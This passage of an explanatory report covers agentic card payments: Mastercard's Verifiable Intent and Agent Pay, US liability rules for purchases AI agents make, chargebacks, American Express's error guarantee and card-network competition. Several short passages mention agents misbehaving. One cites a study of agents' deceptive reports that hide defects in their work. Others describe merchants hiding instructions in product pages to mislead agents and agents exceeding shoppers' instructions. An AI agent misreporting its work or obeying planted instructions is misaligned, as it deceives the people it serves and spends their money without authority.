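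Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to work with, divides the information in the same way. The merchant gets the checkout mandate, and the credential provider, the network and the payment processor get the payment mandate. The issuer would therefore not routinely learn the size of the diapers. Fourez (2026) explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the parties can verify more details when they investigate fraud or a dispute.

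Fourez also expected Mastercard to build the record into Agent Pay within months of March 2026. It is unclear whether every purchase through the September option produces such a record. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, systems of this kind work only where the merchant has adopted them. An agent that fills in an ordinary checkout form might leave the shopper's signed limits but no signed order to compare them with.

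### What the record leaves open

If the agent orders size 2 instead, a $48 box from the right store could still pass every check. The specification has software enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but it treats a product's name, brand, color and size as background information. Afterward, anyone who saw both the shopper's mandate and the agent's order could tell who made the mistake, because the mandate would list size 4 and the order would list size 2.

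A purchase is much harder to judge when the instruction is vague. If the shopper asks for "good diapers" in size 4, the agent might choose a scented brand that the shopper dislikes. The record would prove that the shopper approved those words and that the agent bought size 4 diapers within the budget, but not what the shopper meant by "good". Both sides would have a reasonable case.

The record can also contain a mistake made before anyone signed. If a shopper asks for size 4 but the agent's app writes "size 2" in the mandate, and the shopper approves it without noticing, the signatures are valid and the order matches the mandate. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) call this a formation failure. Their startup, Evolutionairy AI, proposes comparing the merchant's confirmation with the mandate before a payment becomes final. That would catch a size 2 order under a size 4 mandate,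 but they acknowledge that it might not catch an error in the mandate itself. Such errors could be common, given how often people in Yan's experiment approved actions they hadn't requested.

Mastercard leaves dispute resolution out of the specification. Verifiable Intent can supply evidence, but the parties still need a rule for who bears a loss.

### What Mastercard told Fortune

Sataua asked Mastercard about that rule. The company said the protections shoppers value in a card purchase "would be the same in an agentic-powered transaction". When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorized purchase by an agent, it pointed to Verifiable Intent. It didn't specify who would ultimately be responsible if an agent bought something outside the cardholder's instructions.

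Mastercard promises to keep card protections the same, but these mainly cover theft and merchants that don't deliver what they sold. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing from an honest store would therefore have no clear remedy.

Mastercard writes its network's chargeback rules, so it could have explained how they apply to an agent's mistake. It can't fully settle who bears a loss, because federal law sets the minimum protection and the issuer decides whether to offer more.

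### Four kinds of loss under US law

Two federal regulations cover most of these losses. Regulation Z applies to credit cards, and Regulation E applies to debit and prepaid cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both, with an official commentary on how to interpret them. The likely results for a shopper are:

| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card number | At most $50, and usually nothing for an online purchase | $50, $500 or more, depending on how soon the shopper reports it |
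| The agent exceeded its instructions | Probably the shopper's loss, but unsettled | Probably the shopper's loss, but unsettled |
| The agent followed an instruction that the shopper regrets | The shopper's loss | The shopper's loss |
| The merchant sent the wrong goods | The shopper can dispute the charge and withhold payment | Mostly up to the card network's rules and the bank |

### A stolen card number

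Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a credit card purchase is unauthorized if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers whatever reasonably goes with that permission. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behavior leads someone else to reasonably believe the buyer had permission. State law determines whether a buyer had any of these.

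A thief has none of them, so the shopper owes no more than $50. Under the commentary, the issuer can't charge the cardholder anything for an online purchase if the thief uses only details that appear on the card, such as its number, expiry date and security code, because those details don't identify the person using them.

An agentic token might weaken that extra protection. An issuer can claim the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the user, and the CFPB's examples include fingerprints and electronic confirmation. A bank could argue that a passkey meets this condition, but it would gain at most $50, so many banks would probably not bother.

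Debit cards are riskier because the shopper's liability grows if they delay reporting the theft, as eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out. Suppose a thief steals an agent's debit card details and spends $300 on a Monday, and the shopper finds out that day. If the shopper tells the bank on Tuesday, they can lose at most $50. If they wait until the following Monday and the thief spends another $400 on Friday, they could owe $450, which includes $50 for the first purchases and the later $400 if the bank can show that a prompt report would have prevented it.

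The limit at this stage is $500. But if a shopper doesn't report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, they can also be liable for what the thief takes after those 60 days, until they report it. A shopper who uses an agent is more likely to miss this deadline, because they didn't make the purchases personally and may not recognize a fraudulent one.

Both regulations also protect a consumer who loses a card through fraud. That protection should apply when a fake store tricks an agent into entering the card number, although a bank might object that the thief got the number from the agent, not the consumer.

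### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Under the CFPB's commentary on credit cards, a cardholder who gives a card to a family member or coworker has to pay even if that person exceeds the permission they were given, unless the cardholder had already told the issuer that the person could no longer use the card. The rule for debit cards is much the same, and CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* describes the consumer as "fully liable".

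If the same rule applies to agents, a shopper who asks for one lamp and gets four has to pay for all four. Verifiable Intent could prove that the shopper asked for one, but the shopper would still lose the dispute, because under the commentary a cardholder has to pay even when the person they gave permission to has clearly exceeded it.

It is unsettled whether the rule applies to agents. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the shopper made the payment. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning about Perplexity's shopping agent, though under hacking laws. The bank could also argue that the shopper gave access to the company running the agent, and that this company is the "person". The shopper would lose under either argument.

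A shopper with a debit card could reply that Regulation E's exception covers only someone who got the means of access from the consumer. In Agent Pay, the agent gets its token through the card network, and the shopper never gives it the card number. The bank would probably answer that approving a token amounts to handing over a card. Only actual authority counts under Regulation E, however, and the agent had none to buy the extra lamps. The shopper would still have to persuade a court that the company running the agent had started the payment.

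The argument is harder to make for a credit card because apparent authority is enough to make the shopper liable. Verifiable Intent might help, since a store that has received a signed limit of one lamp can't easily claim it believed the agent was free to order four. But the commentary's rule about people who exceed their permission would still be an obstacle.

In the meantime, a shopper should notify the issuer as soon as an agent misbehaves. Removing the agent in an app may not be enough, because both rules refer to notifying the card issuer or bank. The shopper should also try to return the lamps, since a purchase counts as unauthorized only if the consumer gets no benefit from it.

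### Regretted purchases and wrong deliveries

If a shopper tells an agent to book the cheapest flight and it books one with a ten-hour layover, the agent has done what the shopper asked. Neither regulation entitles a shopper to a refund because they regret a purchase, so the shopper depends on the airline's cancellation policy, just as they would if they had booked the flight themselves. The hard cases involve vague instructions. If the shopper asked for a "convenient" flight, they could argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, but they would face the difficulties described above.

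The shopper's position is much stronger when the merchant is at fault. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a credit card customer can dispute a charge for goods that differ from the order, arrive late, come in the wrong quantity or go to the wrong address. The issuer must receive written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. While the issuer investigates, the shopper doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue.

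This procedure doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods that the shopper has accepted. The cardholder has a separate right to raise those complaints with the issuer after trying to resolve them with the merchant. But in most cases, the purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place. A $48 box of diapers would cost too little to qualify.

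Regulation E includes no similar right to dispute faulty or undelivered goods. A debit card customer can still ask the bank for a chargeback, but the right to one comes mainly from the card network's rules.

Verifiable Intent could be most useful in disputes with merchants. The agent placed the order, so the shopper may not know what the store promised. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, AP2 requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers. If that checkout lists size 4 diapers and the store ships size 2, the shopper has strong evidence. But if the agent ordered size 2 and the store shipped it, the store delivered what it agreed to, so the shopper has no billing error to report.

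### Regulators and banks in 2026

US regulators have begun to address these questions but have so far said little that would settle a dispute over four lamps. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned that businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His warning suggests that a company running a shopping agent couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, but it doesn't establish who owes the shopper a refund.

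The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, has examined possible gaps in the two laws behind these regulations. Loyd explains in *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments* that the group didn't call for immediate new regulation and preferred to see first whether existing rules could be adapted. In October, Bramwell (2026) still described the legal protections as "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

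Some banks have tried to settle who bears a loss through their customer terms. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported in November that the bank had updated its terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money. Other large banks have moved to keep agents out of customers' accounts. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the growing use of agents to lead to lawsuits.

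On December 8, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents use their accounts. The inquiry concerns access to bank accounts, not virtual cards given to agents, but its outcome could influence how banks write their card agreements.

A bank's terms can't take away a consumer's protection against theft, because both regulations let an agreement reduce the consumer's liability below the legal limits but not raise it above them. A business with credit cards for ten or more employees can agree to different terms. The terms could matter more when an agent exceeds its instructions, because a bank could use them as evidence that the customer accepted responsibility for the agent.

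### How a chargeback would run

Suppose an agent buys four $50 lamps instead of one, and the store refuses to take any back. The shopper paid with a credit card and disputes $150. The issuer bears the cost at first, because it has already paid the acquirer and the shopper can withhold the $150 during the investigation. With a debit card, the shopper would be without the $150 until the bank credited it, because the money would already have left their account.

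The issuer then looks for grounds for a chargeback. Card networks accept only certain reasons, such as fraud, goods that never arrived, or goods that didn't match their description. If the issuer files a chargeback, the network moves $150 from the acquirer back to the issuer. The acquirer takes the money from the merchant, usually along with a fee. The merchant has lost the money and three lamps. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss instead.

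The merchant can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence such as the order and proof of delivery. If the banks still disagree, they can ask Mastercard to decide, and the losing side typically pays fees as well as the disputed amount. Those fees can make a $150 dispute not worth continuing.

The store should win this dispute because an agent with the shopper's permission to use the card ordered four lamps, and the store delivered four. The issuer would then have to bill the shopper or absorb the $150. Under Regulation Z, the issuer has two billing cycles to decide, up to a maximum of 90 days. After that, it generally can't reverse a credit it has given the shopper, even if new evidence supports the store.

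De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that card disputes can catch a merchant's failure but miss an agent's. A shopper might get around this by reporting the extra lamps as fraud, and an issuer with no record of the shopper's instructions might believe the claim. The merchant would then pay for a mistake it didn't make. Merchants therefore have good reason to want Verifiable Intent, even though it may do less for shoppers.

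The merchant usually bears the loss from ordinary online fraud, but if the shopper confirmed the purchase through 3-D Secure, the loss generally shifts to the card issuer. It is unclear whether Agent Pay's checks also shift the loss to the issuer. A merchant would want to know this before following Mastercard's advice to skip the 3-D Secure prompt for registered agents.

An issuer should also be careful about relying on the agent's account of what happened. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan had nine AI models judge invented reports of completed work, including pairs in which one report was honest and the other hid a defect. None of the models approved the honest reports more often than the deceptive ones. Four models never approved defective work on an agent's word alone, but they also approved no more than half of the legitimate work. These cases involved tasks such as fixing software, not shopping,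 but they suggest the store's record of an order is better evidence than the agent's description of it.

A shopper may not even know where to send a complaint. If the September option uses an agentic token for an existing card, the shopper can go to their usual bank. But if a new issuer provides the virtual card, several companies may share the work of handling complaints. Marqeta, which runs card programs for other businesses, tells its clients to check their contracts for who handles disputes.

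### American Express's promise

American Express went further than Mastercard in April 2026, when it promised to protect customers from charges caused by registered agents' errors. The promise covers the full purchase and other reasonable costs resulting from the error. If a customer approved an instruction for size 4 diapers and the agent ordered size 2, American Express would cover the cost of the box, provided the purchase met its conditions.

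American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists those conditions. The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express, and the agent must be registered and use the company's developer kit. The agent must also have sent American Express the instruction, with the customer's authenticated approval. The customer must first try to return the item, if possible. American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, using words such as "best" or "really nice". For this reason, the promise would probably not cover the scented diapers.

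When American Express announced the protection, it said it would offer it in the future and hadn't finished the specifications for registering agents, so customers may not be able to make a claim yet. American Express can also change the terms at any time.

The promise would still be valuable because it covers the loss that US law probably leaves with the shopper. It would add to the usual dispute process, so customers would keep all their existing rights.

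Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, asked about the cost of the promise. Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, replied that agents would improve over time and that confident customers would bring more spending to the network. This is plausible, but it depends on agents improving faster than people's use of them grows. Gebb also joked that there had probably been as many press releases about agentic commerce as transactions, which suggests that transactions are still few and the promise would cost little at first.

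American Express can make this promise more easily than Mastercard because it both issues cards and runs the network that carries their payments. To match the offer, Mastercard would have to pay for the errors itself, persuade its issuers to pay, or change its rules to make another party pay.

### Who should bear the loss

The strongest argument for making the issuer pay is that it already investigates disputes, has a relationship with the shopper and can spread small losses over millions of customers. US law makes the issuer bear most of the loss from stolen credit cards, which probably makes people more willing to use their cards. But an issuer can recognize a stolen card much more easily than a poor choice of diapers, because it doesn't normally see what the agent bought. If it refunded every disappointing purchase, shoppers would have less reason to write careful instructions, and the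 issuer would probably recover the cost through higher fees or smaller rewards.

Merchants can sometimes fix a mistake more cheaply than anyone else. A store can take back an unopened box of diapers and resell it, while a refund from the bank leaves the shopper with a box that nobody uses. A merchant should also pay if it misled the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a product page. But an honest store that ships what an agent ordered has done nothing wrong. If it had to pay for agents' mistakes, it would have a reason to block agents, and many stores are already wary of them.

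The agent's developer has the most control over how often these mistakes happen, since it chooses the model, tests it and decides when the agent should stop and ask. A developer that had to pay for errors would have a strong reason to choose a better model. But a small developer may not be able to pay, and a cautious one might make its agent ask about every purchase. If the shopper built the agent, there is no separate developer to charge.

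It seems fair for the shopper to bear the loss from a vague instruction that the agent read reasonably, or from a request they later regret. Only the shopper knows what they really wanted, and they also choose the agent and set its limits. A spending limit caps this loss, which makes it easier to justify than unlimited responsibility for an agent with access to a whole bank account. The argument against making the shopper bear losses is that they can't inspect the model and may not know when the developer replaces it.

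A sensible arrangement would probably divide the losses according to what went wrong. When the signed instruction was specific and the agent clearly departed from it, the issuer could refund the shopper and recover the money from the developer. Mastercard could require developers to accept this rule when they register an agent, and Verifiable Intent would provide the evidence. Shoppers would bear the losses from vague instructions and purchases they regret, and merchants would remain responsible for wrong deliveries. Mastercard hasn't announced such a rule, so a shopper who turns off approvals in the September option may have to pay for the agent's mistakes, up to the limit they set.

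## Who uses it, who earns from it and who competes

Mastercard and Alchemy don't appear to have published how many shoppers have taken that risk, or how many purchases agents have made through the September option. Mastercard's next results, released on October 29, 2026, covered July through September, so they included only the option's first two weeks.

Those results don't separate agents' purchases from anyone else's. In *Mastercard revenue gains 14% to $9.8bn as services rise 19%*, Rijo (2026) reports that Mastercard's network handled 49.3 billion transactions in the quarter and notes that the company gave no revenue figure for its AI shopping tools. *Mastercard Inc Earnings*, a summary of Mastercard's investor call by the financial research company AlphaSense, reports that executives described consumer adoption as early and the volume of agentic payments as not yet significant, though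 growing at "impressive" weekly rates.

At a company this size, "not yet significant" could cover a lot of purchases. If agents had made one in every 10,000 of the quarter's transactions, that would be almost 5 million purchases, which an investor could still reasonably ignore. The growth rate is also hard to interpret without a starting number. A service that grows 10 percent a week grows about 140-fold in a year, but one that began with 100 purchases a day would still end the year with only about 14,000 a day.

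Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, sounded more excited in October. He told Roberts that agentic shopping had reached "a bit of a turning point", and credited mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. But he gave no volume figures, and said the industry was rapidly approaching "real adoption".

Figures from other companies don't fill the gap. CoinGecko's *Top Agent Cards for 2026* reports that Visa had counted hundreds of agent purchases by December 2025, but these were controlled trials. The online store platform Shopify reported a sevenfold rise in visits from AI tools during 2025 and an elevenfold rise in purchases attributed to AI (Çıtak, 2025, *Shopify bets big on “agentic commerce” revolution*). Most of those buyers presumably found a product with AI and then paid for it themselves. The increase is good evidence that people like shopping with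 AI's help, but little evidence of whether they would let an agent pay.

### What shoppers say they would allow

The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned a survey of fashion shoppers in the US and UK on that question and released the results on September 16, the day before the launch. Only 7 percent said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them at all. Sataua, who reported the results in Fortune, doesn't say how many people were surveyed or when.

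The 7 percent figure is relevant because a purchase without approval under set conditions is almost exactly what the September option offers. But clothes are probably one of the hardest things to delegate, because fit and taste matter and many people enjoy choosing. The same shoppers might happily let an agent reorder dishwasher tablets. ACI sells payment technology and presented the findings as a reason for merchants to build confidence in agentic shopping, so it has an interest in the subject.

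These shoppers did want some help from AI. Price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers were the most popular features, each chosen by 35 percent, while 18 percent chose personalized suggestions. An AI tool can provide all three without a card.

Yan's experiment is the closest independent comparison. Nearly everyone in it who could set a spending rule chose to have the assistant ask first. The group was small, but the result suggests that reluctance isn't limited to fashion. People may also insist on making the final decision and then not make it very carefully, since the same group approved most of the unrequested actions they saw.

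Merchants are also hesitant about letting agents complete purchases. According to research in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Expands Agentic Suite to Help Merchants Scale AI Shopping*, 31 percent of merchants planned to invest within a year in automated product search and comparison, compared with 26 percent for completing a checkout on a consumer's behalf. Nearly half categorized more advanced features, such as autonomous checkout, as "later or never." Forty-six percent named pricing as the function they were least willing to hand to an agent.

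Mastercard's answer to this reluctance, as it told Sataua, is that "It's a matter of when, not if, people use it." Mastercard is clearly right that people will use AI, since huge numbers already do, but that doesn't show they will let it spend money unsupervised. Chiro Aikat, co-president of Mastercard's US business, acknowledged the difference in an interview published on the day of the launch. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026) reports Aikat's figure of about 132 million consumers using AI, and adds that greater use hasn't led directly to greater willingness to delegate purchases.

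A survey answer is still a weak guide to what people will do in a few years. Most of the people ACI asked had probably never used an agent that could pay, and habits do change once something is convenient. Contactless payments, for example, made up 81 percent of in-person purchases on Mastercard's network in the third quarter of 2026. But a person who taps a card has already chosen the goods, so switching to contactless took much less trust than letting an agent pay would. The best evidence would be the share of September option users who turn approvals off and leave them off, which Mastercard could presumably measure.

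### Who gets the fee on a $50 purchase

When an agent buys something, the same companies earn money as on any other card purchase. CoinGecko found no separate charge to consumers in either Mastercard's or Visa's program, and the standard card fees apply.

The merchant pays those fees and generally recovers them through its prices. The store paid $1.25 in fees on the $50 lamp. The issuer's 90 cents, called interchange, helps pay for the weeks of free credit, fraud losses and the shopper's rewards. On a card that gives back 1 percent, the shopper gets 50 of those 90 cents. The acquirer's 35 cents pays for connecting the store to the card system and for the risk that the store fails. Interchange is usually much lower on debit cards, and some governments cap it.

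Mastercard sets many interchange rates but doesn't receive the interchange. Its own fees come out of the issuer's 90 cents and the acquirer's 35. In the third quarter, its network business brought in about $5.75 billion, while people spent or withdrew $2.95 trillion on Mastercard's cards. That averages about 0.2 percent, or roughly 10 cents on a $50 lamp. The amount for any one purchase could be quite different, because Mastercard charges more for cross-border payments and gives rebates to banks that bring it business.

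Ten cents a payment can support a program because Mastercard earns it on a very large number of payments and can also raise its prices. Morningstar's *Mastercard 3Q Profit Rises on Payment Network, Services Growth* (2026) attributes the network's 11 percent revenue growth partly to higher prices.

Agents could also increase the number of payments without anyone spending more. Early in 2026, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, called this a "transaction opportunity", because an agent might split one shopper's basket among many merchants, according to Digital Transactions (2026). For example, an agent might find better prices by dividing a $100 order of household goods equally among four stores instead of buying from one. At 2.9 percent plus 30 cents per payment, one store would have paid $3.20 in fees, while the four together would pay $4.10 on the same $100 of sales. Mastercard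 would receive only part of the extra 90 cents, but it would also process four transactions instead of one.

The transactions also provide valuable data. In the July call transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Mastercard Inc Earnings Call*, Miebach said that the more payments Mastercard routes itself, the more data it has for its other services and the more easily it can sell them. These services, which include fraud detection, security and consulting, brought in $4.06 billion in the third quarter, or 41 percent of revenue. They grew 19 percent, faster than the network.

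Mastercard expects agents to increase demand for fraud protection and dispute resolution, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026). It could therefore earn money both from agents' purchases and from helping banks and merchants deal with the problems those purchases cause. This gives Mastercard a reason to enter the market before the risks are settled, though it still has reason to limit agents' mistakes, since too many would drive shoppers away.

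### Why Mastercard wants agents to use cards

Mastercard earns little or nothing when a shopper pays a store by ordinary bank transfer or sends a stablecoin from one wallet to another. People seldom switch to these methods to save a merchant money, because they don't see the card fee and they like their card rewards. An AI agent could switch more readily.

Suppose the lamp store offers the lamp for $49 to anyone who pays by bank transfer, and the transfer costs almost nothing. The store keeps $49 instead of the $48.75 it would get from a $50 card sale. The shopper saves a dollar, more than the 50 cents in rewards from the card. Few people would set up a bank transfer to save a dollar on a lamp, but an agent could check for such offers on every purchase. It would also have to account for the card's credit and dispute rights, which the shopper would lose, and a badly designed agent might compare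 only prices.

This possibility helps explain why Mastercard wants agents to pay with a token for the card the shopper picked. That protects shoppers from an agent that quietly uses a worse payment method. It also protects Mastercard and its banks, because a card the shopper chose once stays in use for every later purchase.

Card payments also have room to grow. Miebach told investors in July that only a third of consumer transactions worldwide were on cards, a figure from the company's last investor day. Much of the rest is cash, which an agent can't use. If agents take over purchases that people used to make with cash, those purchases will move to some form of electronic payment, and Mastercard wants them to be on cards.

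Mastercard has also prepared for the possibility that shoppers will pay with stablecoins instead of cards. It acquired BVNK, whose technology connects stablecoins to ordinary payment systems, and is building a platform on which banks could offer accounts that hold both stablecoins and ordinary money. Mastercard could then earn money from stablecoin payments, although it is unclear whether it would earn as much as it does from cards.

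### What Alchemy might earn

Alchemy and Mastercard don't appear to have published the financial terms of their partnership, so it isn't known which company, if either, pays the other. Alchemy hasn't disclosed what it charges for AgentCard either, according to CoinGecko.

How Alchemy could earn money depends on how the option works. If the agent uses a token for a card the shopper already has, the interchange goes to the shopper's bank, and Alchemy has no obvious claim to a share. It would probably charge developers instead, either by subscription or per request. If a new issuer provides the virtual card, that issuer could share its interchange with Alchemy. Companies that run card programs with partner banks often share interchange this way.

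Stripe's published prices suggest what developers might pay. Stripe charges 10 cents for each virtual card and, after the first $500,000 of spending, another 0.2 percent plus 20 cents for each payment. Past that threshold, a $50 purchase on a new card would cost the developer 40 cents. But Stripe provides the card account, so Alchemy might have to charge much less for only making a connection. If it charged 10 cents a purchase, a million purchases would bring in $100,000, too little to employ many engineers.

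Alchemy may therefore care more about attracting developers than about early income from payments. A developer who starts with AgentCard might later buy Alchemy's blockchain services, which are its main business. This is speculation, but it would explain why Alchemy entered a market with so few transactions.

### Visa, OpenAI and Meta

Mastercard's competitors include another card network and AI companies that shoppers already use. They differ mainly in who approves a purchase and what the merchant pays.

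| | What the shopper gets | Who approves a purchase | What the merchant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's September option | A virtual card with limits on spending and retailers | The shopper, who can turn approvals off | Presumably the usual card fees |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | An existing Visa card with a spending limit and a list of approved merchants | The shopper, each time, in the early rollout | The usual card fees |
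| OpenAI's Instant Checkout, until March 2026 | Purchases inside ChatGPT | The shopper | From January 2026, a 4 percent fee for US Shopify merchants |
| Meta's Muse | An agent that finds products and works through the checkout | The shopper | No reported fee to Meta |

Visa Intelligent Commerce is the closest rival. It lets a merchant check the agent's identity and a consent record signed by the shopper's card issuer. In Visa's example, a person tells ChatGPT to buy wireless headphones for under $150. In the early rollout, the shopper gets a notification and approves the purchase, though Visa expects to loosen this as people come to trust agents. At the time of the September launch, Visa still described the product as being deployed.

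For now, Mastercard seems to offer shoppers more freedom. It may have done so before the September option, because CoinGecko described Agent Pay in mid-2026 as a program in which the shopper consents at the start and doesn't approve each payment. AgentCard follows Visa's approval process, so an agent built with Alchemy's tools might have to ask before paying with a shopper's Visa card but not with the same shopper's Mastercard. The two programs look much alike to merchants, and a store that accepts one network's cards almost certainly accepts the other's.

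OpenAI's Instant Checkout was more ambitious and cost merchants more. From January 26, 2026, OpenAI charged US merchants on Shopify 4 percent of each sale, or $2 on a $50 lamp. If the store also paid the usual $1.25 to accept the card, its fees would total $3.25, or 6.5 percent of the price.

OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout in March. CoinGecko, citing Forbes, reports that only about a dozen of the millions of eligible Shopify merchants had connected to it, and that OpenAI still had no system of its own for collecting US sales tax. The fee is probably only part of the explanation, since merchants often pay more than 4 percent to sell through online marketplaces or to advertise, and they will accept a high fee for customers they couldn't otherwise reach. With so few stores connected, ChatGPT couldn't offer shoppers much to buy, which gave other stores little reason to join.

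But OpenAI kept working on payments, and in June it partnered with Visa to make it easier for developers and merchants to accept payments started by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026). The partnership lets agents pay with Visa tokens in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The companies haven't disclosed the commercial terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still takes a share of these sales.

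Muse competes with Mastercard for the shopper's attention more than for the payment. It leaves final approval to the user, which most people in ACI's survey seem to want. Somebody still has to process the payment, and Roberts describes Agent Pay as a way for agents like Muse to pay retailers and even settle parking tickets. If Muse becomes popular, Mastercard could benefit without persuading anyone to use its own September option. But a company with a very popular agent gains bargaining power over card networks. It could ask them for a share of the fees or steer its users toward its own payment method.

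### Mastercard's partnership with OpenAI

Mastercard has since formed its own partnership with OpenAI. Miebach mentioned it on the October earnings call, but it got little attention until PYMNTS reported on it on November 2. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026), he said the partnership includes the use of Agent Pay and "goes well beyond" that. AlphaSense lists the other parts of the partnership as joint growth in services and "AI transformation", which presumably means Mastercard will use more of OpenAI's technology in its own business.

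In October 2025, Miebach told investors that Mastercard was already setting safety and security standards with OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard CEO Sees ‘Long Runway’ for Agentic Commerce* reports. It is unclear what the new agreement lets a ChatGPT user with a Mastercard do that they couldn't do before.

Mastercard's partnership with OpenAI could matter more to agentic payments than the one with Alchemy, because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI can deal with Mastercard directly, and so can Shopify, which uses Agent Pay through its Shop Pay checkout. A developer with a small shopping agent can't easily negotiate with a card network, and would have good reason to go through Alchemy. If so, the September option's success depends partly on whether shoppers use agents from many small companies or mostly from a few large ones.

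### Whether this is a "land grab"

Phil Bruno, ACI Worldwide's chief strategy and growth officer, told Sataua that the card companies' efforts were "a land grab for infrastructure standards". He argued that if the networks set the standards, they could "keep the commerce in their environments for decades to come." This is plausible because standards are hard to replace once merchants have built systems around them. A network that registers agents, issues their tokens and records what shoppers asked for would also be hard to replace.

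Alchemy and OpenAI both work with both networks, so neither network seems to have demanded exclusivity. A developer who uses a company like Alchemy doesn't have to choose between the networks, so it seems unlikely that either can keep agents to itself.

The technical standards are also less exclusive than the phrase "land grab" suggests. Mastercard and Visa share an open method for signing agents' requests, and anyone can use the Verifiable Intent specification. Other companies have their own standards. For example, OpenAI and Stripe have the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google has the Universal Commerce Protocol. According to Stripe's *The three biggest agentic commerce trends from NRF 2026*, retailers that use Stripe's commerce software won't need to do extra work to support Google's protocol, because one setup covers all of these protocols.

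It is also hard to tell which standards are worth owning. Lambert told Roberts that a year earlier, he and other industry leaders had expected agentic shopping to be built on two technical protocols, one of them the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Consumer agents like Muse had already made that assumption outdated.

The networks don't need exclusive partners to be profitable. Nearly every store that takes Visa also takes Mastercard, many banks issue both, and plenty of people carry both. Even so, Mastercard kept about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit in the third quarter. Merchants can't easily use one network to bargain with the other, because a store that refuses either one loses customers. Alchemy and every other intermediary for agents could likewise end up supporting both networks because their customers expect it.

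Bruno's claim is therefore more convincing as a description of the two networks' shared goal. *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Capital One as racing to build trusted payment systems for agents. They compete for each shopper's card, but they all gain if agents get used to paying by card before bank transfers or stablecoins become easy alternatives. An open standard can serve that goal if agents that follow it still need a card network's token to pay.

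Alchemy is an awkward ally for card networks. It helps them reach developers now, but if stablecoins become cheaper and offer shoppers similar protection, Alchemy could easily move its customers to them. Mastercard may have decided that being one of Alchemy's options was better than leaving everyday purchases to Visa.
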